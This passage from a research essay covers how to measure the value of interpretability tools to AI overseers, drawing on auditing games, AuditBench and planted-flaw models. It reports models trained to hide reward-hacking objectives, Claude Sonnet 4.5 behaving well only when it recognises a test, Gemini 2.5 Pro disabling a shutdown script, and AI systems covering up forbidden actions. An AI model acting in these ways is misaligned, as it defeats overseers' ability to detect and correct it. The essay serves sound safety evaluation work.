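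The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into learned directions called features, of which this one had 8,192. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of what seemed to activate each one. Qwen3-14B also stood in for the human overseer. It gave its verdict after seeing either no explanation or the one to five most important features for that comment.

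The theoretic value of the features, for an ideal reasoner who sees nothing else, rose until there were three and then levelled off. At that point it was within about 4% of the value of having all the facts of the case. The stand-in overseer's gains came later:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
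| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Half of the overseer's final gain came from the fourth and fifth features, which an ideal reasoner would hardly have needed. A display designed by rate–distortion theory would have included only three features, because the rest use up attention and barely reduce the error. The overseer did better with the extra features, perhaps because they repeated the same evidence in a form it could recognise. A score based only on the information present would not have captured this improvement.

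The plateau is only an estimate. To avoid overfitting, Guo and colleagues sorted similar displays into at most 100 groups before calculating the theoretic value, which could have hidden some of what the later features added. They did not report mutual information, so the audit can't show whether it also levelled off at three features.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the gains. Only the instructions that came with features told the language model to act as a security analyst. This probably doesn't explain the gains, because the one-feature version had the same instructions and gained nothing. A fairer comparison would have included random features, like the random highlights in the fake-review experiment. A language model may also be better or worse than a person at using a list of features.

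The verdicts were also about single comments, whereas an overseer has to judge a whole model and can combine verdicts on many comments. If someone is right about 60% of comments and their errors are independent, the majority of their verdicts on 101 comments will be right about the model 98% of the time. If they are right about 64% of comments, the majority will be right 99.8% of the time. A 4-point gain per comment may therefore matter little to an overseer with plenty of comments, and more to one with only a few. The experiment also used only two models, so it is hard to say whether the features revealed toxic training in general or some other difference between those two.

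### Audits scored by success

An auditing game tests investigators on a model whose flaw the organisers already know. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how it was scored during training and to conceal that it was doing so. Human teams who didn't know this then investigated the model, and three of the four found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The paper also inspired the audit by Guo and colleagues.

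This shows that people can sometimes succeed at such an audit, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. The total also doesn't show how much any one tool helped, which would require comparing teams that had the tool with similar teams that did not. Such comparisons are hard to run with people, because nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer.

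Sheshadri and colleagues got round this in AuditBench by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. If a correct guess scores 1, a tool's behavioural value for this investigator is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate with chat alone. The text-opening tool raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, the most of any tool, and the honesty tool lowered it by 13.2 points.

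For each question, the honesty tool returned both the target's normal reply and an altered one, so the investigator could have ignored the altered replies. But those often contained confessions to faults the target didn't have, and the investigator spent its effort following up the confessions.

Some tools do well in standalone tests but don't help the investigator, a pattern Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They ran two kinds of standalone test. In one, a language model read a fixed batch of a tool's outputs and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence of it. The second is easier to pass than a real audit, because recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than coming up with the answer.

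Their detailed results support the finding, but the reasons vary from tool to tool. When the investigator had to write its own openings for the target to continue, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. The standalone test used a single opening word, "Dear", which the researchers had chosen, so it measured how well the tool works when used by someone more experienced. The investigator had trouble interpreting the sparse autoencoder's output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool reported features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

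In other cases the tool crowded out better work. One tool gave the investigator 50 summaries of conversations in which another AI had already probed the target. Investigators who read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect was very different for different behaviours:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with the summaries |
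|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Across these two behaviours, the summaries gained 24 runs and lost 23. An overseer who considers both behaviours equally bad should be almost indifferent to having the summaries. An overseer should want them if they consider misplaced agreement twice as bad as the other behaviour, and refuse them if they consider it half as bad. A single success rate hides this choice because it gives every behaviour the same weight.

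The sparse autoencoder was similarly uneven. It helped little on average, but for one group of models it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 when the hidden behaviour was hostility to AI regulation. Three other tools found that behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

Converting these success rates into bits would require further assumptions. Ten random guesses from the list of 14 behaviours would include the right one 71% of the time, which is better than the investigator did with any tool, so the investigator must have been searching a far larger set of possibilities. The conversion would need a probability for each of them, which nobody has. Counting successes has the practical advantage of requiring only someone who can recognise the right answer.

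But an investigator who is good at naming flaws may still do badly at the release decision. Every AuditBench model has a flaw, and wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would clear a sound model or wrongly report a flaw in it. In the release decision, all of Tool B's value comes from its all-clear. A tool that found every planted flaw but also produced a convincing account of a flaw in every sound model would do very well on AuditBench and be useless to that overseer.

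### How the flaw got into the model

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. AuditBench trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, then gave each model one of two kinds of training against confessing. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An overseer therefore can't judge a tool by its overall average without knowing which kind of test model the real system resembles.

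Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found this in *How to train your model organism*, which re-examined two published collections of such models. In one collection, the models had learned a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. They scored 86% as high as the original model on general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues used a gentler method to retrain 80 of these models to follow the same rules, which repaired much of the damage.

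They then tested nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In the second collection, 19 models with harmless quirks, it also did better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76. So a tool's low score may partly reflect damage to the test model. These are correlations, though, and the damage may not have caused the tool to fail.

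Real flaws may differ from planted ones in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind leaves concentrated traces in a model, which could make the planted flaws easier to find than flaws that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores tools by how much they improve an AI agent's performance, but says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

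## How interpretability evaluations could measure decision value

Full audits take a long time, so researchers usually judge interpretability tools by quicker measurements. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sort these measurements into five groups. The first four concern the explanation and the model: whether the explanation gives weight to the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it stays the same when someone reruns the method, and whether the components it names cause the behaviour. Only the fifth measures whether people can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five, but admit that human studies are slow and expensive.

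### What today's metrics count

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, usually gets two scores. One is the number of features it needs at a time. The other is how well those features rebuild the original activity, which researchers often express as the share of variance left unexplained:

UV = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the activity, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average. A score of 0 means a perfect copy, and a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

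Together, the two scores are a form of rate–distortion theory in which the state is the model's internal activity, the rate is the number of bits needed to describe the active features, and the distortion is squared error. Identifying which 5 of 8,192 features are active takes about 58 bits, and describing how strongly each is active takes more. Adding the bits needed to correct the remaining error gives a description length, which combines both scores in one number. The toxic-comment audit used an autoencoder with 8,192 features to answer a question with 1 bit of uncertainty, but neither score depends on whether the features preserve that bit.

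Loss recovery comes a little closer to behaviour. Researchers replace the activity with the rebuilt version, let the model carry on, and measure how much worse it predicts text:

LR = (L_rebuilt − L_removed) / (L_original − L_removed).

Here L is the average prediction loss, and "removed" means replaced with zeros, an average or noise. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 10.0 with the activity removed and 2.4 with the rebuilt version, the recovery is 95%. Suppose the autoencoder drops everything the model uses for a dangerous behaviour that occurs in one text in 10,000, and this adds 5 to the loss on those texts. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and the recovery falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

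*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. It doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to read, yet they became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, revealing details such as a user's likely occupation. AI investigators using the method also beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark.

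The audit result is better evidence for an overseer than the rebuilding score. The reader in the training exercise is a second copy of the model, so the text could in principle come to contain a code that people don't understand. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the description may include thoughts the model never had. The rebuilding score is weak protection against such invented thoughts, because a false sentence doesn't lower the score if the second copy has learned to ignore it.

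More identifying detail can also make a worse description. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) compared ordinary features, which describe one word or word fragment at a time, with features computed from the average activity over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time using the ordinary features and 74% of the time using the averaged ones. By Fano's inequality, these rates require at least 2.9 and 1.7 bits of information about which turn was correct, out of a possible 3.3. But when asked which features described the turn more completely, the judge chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. The ordinary features often contained exact phrases from the turn, which made the turn easy to identify but didn't convey what had happened in it.

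Other tests ask what a reader can do with an explanation. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it),

where the reader predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. This is a behavioural value with a payoff of 1 for each correct prediction. It treats all predictions as equally important, even one that would reveal a hidden loyalty.

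Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tests a more useful prediction, the effect of suppressing a feature. Researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one feature per group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, scoring 0 if it put the right one first and 1 if it put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. With the standard description, a list of the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457. Adding the output words that each feature promotes only lowered the score to 0.446. Instead adding a list of the later features that each one acts on lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355. The standard descriptions were therefore hardly better than guessing for identifying which feature to act on, although ten groups is a small sample.

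Debugging utility is the closest of these metrics to a decision:

P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it).

It still scores fixing a typing error the same as fixing a dangerous one, and it doesn't penalize new errors that the repair causes. Guo and colleagues avoid the second problem by treating the whole repaired model as the action and its performance on new data as the payoff.

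| Metric | What it is about | Nearest candidate measure | What an overseer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Internal activity | Distortion | Which errors affect the decision |
| Number of active features | Internal activity | Rate | Whether people can use the features |
| Loss recovery | Predicting text | Distortion | What happens to rare behaviour |
| Rebuilding activity from text | Internal activity | Distortion | Whether the text is true and means the same to a person |
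| Picking out the right turn | A conversation | Mutual information | Whether the identifying details matter |
| Explanation utility | The model's next outputs | Value, at one point per prediction | Which predictions matter |
| Debugging utility | Known errors | Value, at one point per repair | How bad each error is, and what the repair breaks |
| Audit success | A hidden flaw | Value, at one point per flaw | How often sound models are accused |

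### Two laboratories change their targets

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders and measuring reconstruction error against the number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that the scores improved, but that they couldn't tell from a somewhat smaller error what the tool could do. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one.

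They learned more from proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. As Nanda explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name. Researchers can't tell from a reconstruction score which of these two uses a sparse autoencoder is suited to.

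The team's main example of useful work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. An overseer relying on the original tests would have accepted a good result that the model could produce whenever it recognised a test. The technique that exposed the problem was very simple and left nearly all of the model's workings unexplained.

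Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the cheapest method first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A full account of its internal activity would have contained far more bits, but probably wouldn't have led to a different fix.

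Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful to overseers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while methods that translate internal activity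 into text now support monitors in daily use. These methods aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Guo and colleagues point out that an improvement on a task, even a practical one, is hard to interpret unless we know how much improvement was possible. A gain of 4 percentage points is disappointing if 30 were possible but excellent if only 5 were.

### A trial in seven steps

An evaluator can turn Guo and colleagues' definitions into a trial of a tool for overseers:

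1. Name the decision: the actions, the possible states, the probability of each state and the payoffs.
2. Collect systems whose true state the organisers know, including sound ones.
3. Work out the best payoff that anyone could get without a signal.
4. Estimate what an ideal reasoner would get with the tool.
5. Measure what overseers get without the tool.
6. Give the tool to some overseers, chosen at random, and measure what they get with it.
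7. Report the gain, how much of the attainable payoff the overseers reached, and how long they took.

Rare flaws make the second step difficult, because if 1% of systems are misaligned, a realistic test set would need 10,000 models to include 100 misaligned ones. But Bertschinger and Rauh showed that changing the probability of a state is equivalent to rescaling its payoffs, so half of the test models can be flawed if the payoffs change to match. In the release decision, the payoff for releasing a sound system becomes 1 × 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the loss from releasing a flawed one becomes 200 × 0.01/0.5 = 4. Any release policy then has the same average payoff as in the original decision. The EVPI is still 0.99, and releasing everything still averages −1.01. An ideal reasoner would choose the same actions in both versions, but people may treat a common loss of 4 differently from a rare loss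 of 200, so it would be worth giving some participants the original version as a check.

If the third and fourth steps show little room for improvement, evaluators can skip the remaining steps. Guo and colleagues ran this check on hospital records and chest X-rays, where the decision was whether to order a biopsy. An ideal reasoner gained 0.12 from having all the facts, about a quarter of the payoff available without them, so there was room for improvement. But four common kinds of explanation, on their own, added little to the information already in doctors' decisions, which the researchers had inferred from radiology reports. An explanation might still have helped doctors use the X-rays better.

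Overseers may also know things the organisers haven't recorded. To check, the evaluator can give the ideal reasoner the overseers' decisions as well as the recorded facts. If its payoff rises, the decisions contain information missing from the records, and the higher payoff is the right benchmark.

Both groups in the sixth step need the same briefing and the same access to the models. A third group could receive the tool's output for a different model, which would serve the same purpose as the random highlights in the fake-review experiment. The evaluator also can't treat ten people judging one flawed model as equivalent to one person judging ten flawed models.

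### When every report is unique

The ideal benchmark is easy to calculate for a tool that produces a flag, because each reading occurs many times. But a tool that writes a report for each model may never produce the same text twice. If an evaluator has 200 reports on 200 models, a program can memorise which report belongs to which model and then predict every state correctly, even if the reports are gibberish. Its average payoff would be 0.99, as if the tool provided perfect information. Estimating the mutual information between the reports and the state from simple counts would also give the maximum possible value.

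Guo and colleagues reduce this overfitting by coarsening, which means treating similar signals as the same signal. Their procedure sorts the explanations into groups, then sorts the facts of the cases into smaller groups within those. A case's smaller group therefore determines its explanation group, so the facts remain at least as informative as the explanation. The procedure estimates the probability of each state in each group from half of the data and tests the resulting decisions on the other half. It tries many numbers of groups. Among those whose average payoff is less than 0.01 higher on the first half than on the second, it keeps the one with the best overall payoff.

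That tolerance would be too strict for a small trial of the release decision. With 100 models in each half, releasing one more flawed model lowers the average by 4/100 = 0.04, which is four times the tolerance. The evaluator would need many more models or a looser tolerance.

Coarsening also discards details, and an overseer who reads the full report might notice one of them and beat the supposed ideal. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants should see the same coarsened signals. But an overseer considering buying a report wants to know how well people do with the full version. An evaluator who tests the full version can still publish the coarsened benchmark if they describe it as an estimate that people might exceed.

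### The two vendors on trial

One of the two vendors from the start sells the Dossier, a long report on a model's features, and the other sells the Alarm, a single warning. In a hypothetical trial with invented figures, an evaluator tests both products on 100 flawed and 100 sound models.

The Dossier contains proof of the flaw for 70 of the flawed models and never flags a sound one. The Alarm goes off for 95 of the flawed models, but also for 15 of the sound ones. Three groups of overseers can chat with each model before deciding whether to release it. One group has no tool, another has the Dossier and the third has the Alarm. For simplicity, assume that nothing in the chats would change an ideal reasoner's decision.

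| | No tool | Dossier | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about misalignment, at a 1% prior | – | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| Ideal payoff per system | 0 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Sound models that overseers release | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Flawed models that overseers release | 25% | 20% | 6% |
| Overseers' payoff per system | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the ideal payoff reached | – | 50% | 77% |
| Extra time per system | – | 3 hours | 10 minutes |

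An overseer who saw only the first row would choose the Dossier, because it provides 64% of the available information about misalignment, compared with 28% for the Alarm.

The Alarm does better in the other rows, which also show why. Overseers get only half the value they could from the Dossier, so a clearer layout or some training might help. But even an ideal reader of the Dossier would earn 0.39, less than ordinary overseers earn with the Alarm. To match the Alarm, the vendor would therefore have to make the Dossier miss fewer flaws. Reading the Dossier also takes three hours per system, which is worthwhile only if those hours cost less than the 0.19 that overseers earn with it. If the two tools' mistakes are unrelated, an overseer who already has the Alarm would gain at most another 0.07 from the Dossier.

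The Dossier raises the average payoff by 0.30 compared with the group without a tool, and the Alarm raises it by 0.68. In both cases, 0.10 of the gain only makes up for the unaided group's bad releases, and telling people to withhold every system would have gained as much. Guo and colleagues consider it a sign of poor task design when people do worse than someone who knows only the prior. The shares in the table therefore start from 0, the payoff for withholding everything.

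The evaluator should publish the assumed loss and the raw error rates along with these results. For an ideal reasoner, the Dossier would be worth more than the Alarm if the loss from releasing a misaligned system were less than about 59, instead of the assumed 200. With 5 misses in 100 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for the Alarm's true miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. This uncertainty alone puts the Alarm's ideal value anywhere from 0.62 to 0.81.

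### Where bits still help

Evaluators can use mutual information as a first screen, because calculating it costs far less than running a trial with people. On the value curve for the release decision, a tool that supplies 0.001 bits is worth at most about 0.08 per system. If it costs 0.10 to use, the evaluator can reject it without recruiting anyone. The screen can only rule tools out, because a tool that supplies many bits may still have no value, as Tool C showed.

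The screen is safest for tools that produce a simple reading. For long texts, estimators such as InfoNCE can greatly underestimate mutual information, so an evaluator who relied on them could reject good tools.

Measuring information in bits can also show where it gets lost between the model and the overseer. Suppose the Dossier's vendor produces a one-page summary that carries only 0.030 of the original 0.051 bits about misalignment. The summary has dropped evidence that rewording can't restore. If the summary keeps all 0.051 bits and overseers still do badly, the vendor should look for a problem in the presentation or in how people use it. *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that are faithful to the model from explanations that people can understand, and argues that current methods concentrate on faithfulness.

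### Planted flaws, rehearsed tests and basic science

The trial needs systems with known flaws, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the flaws deliberately. AuditBench and the work on damaged test models showed that a tool's score can depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaws. Nanda and colleagues don't count models with deliberately planted behaviours among the settings they consider reliably useful, because such models may have oddities that real ones lack. They still welcome good projects that use these models, but expect a stronger argument for how the results will carry over to real ones.

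Real incidents could supply some more natural cases. Once investigators have established why a model misbehaved, an evaluator can give the same model to overseers who don't know the answer. Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested would make a good case. But these cases would include only flaws that someone has already caught, so they would probably make tools look better than they are. Evaluators should report results on planted and natural flaws separately, and a tool that does well on both deserves more trust than its average score on either set alone would justify.

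Tool builders can also learn to pass a particular test. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of their approach, warns that the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal.

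Reconstruction error and mutual information share this weakness, as the degenerate outputs in the Python experiment showed, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. The organisers can at least detect the problem by keeping some kinds of flaw secret from the tool builders. If the Alarm catches 95% of the familiar kinds and 60% of the secret ones, the difference roughly measures how far its builders have fitted it to the test. The secret flaws have to change from one trial to the next, or builders will learn those too.

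The objection from basic science is harder to answer with a better trial. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of theories they had not yet invented. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They think the field already does too much of it, because many researchers find it more attractive than practical work. As a compromise, they would let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the finding makes a difference. Anthropic's team is continuing some basic research alongside its safety work.

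Two weeks would have been too short for the recent work in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which describes months spent studying individual neurons. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which was a major reason for building sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that in InceptionV1, an early image model, this mixing came largely from fixable problems in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that didn't change the network's size or training data. If this holds more widely, researchers may be able to study networks directly, without first building a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

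A separate project at Anthropic has already tested a similar idea in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change models' behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An evaluator could now run a trial to measure how much these neurons improve an overseer's decisions, which would have been impossible before this research was done.
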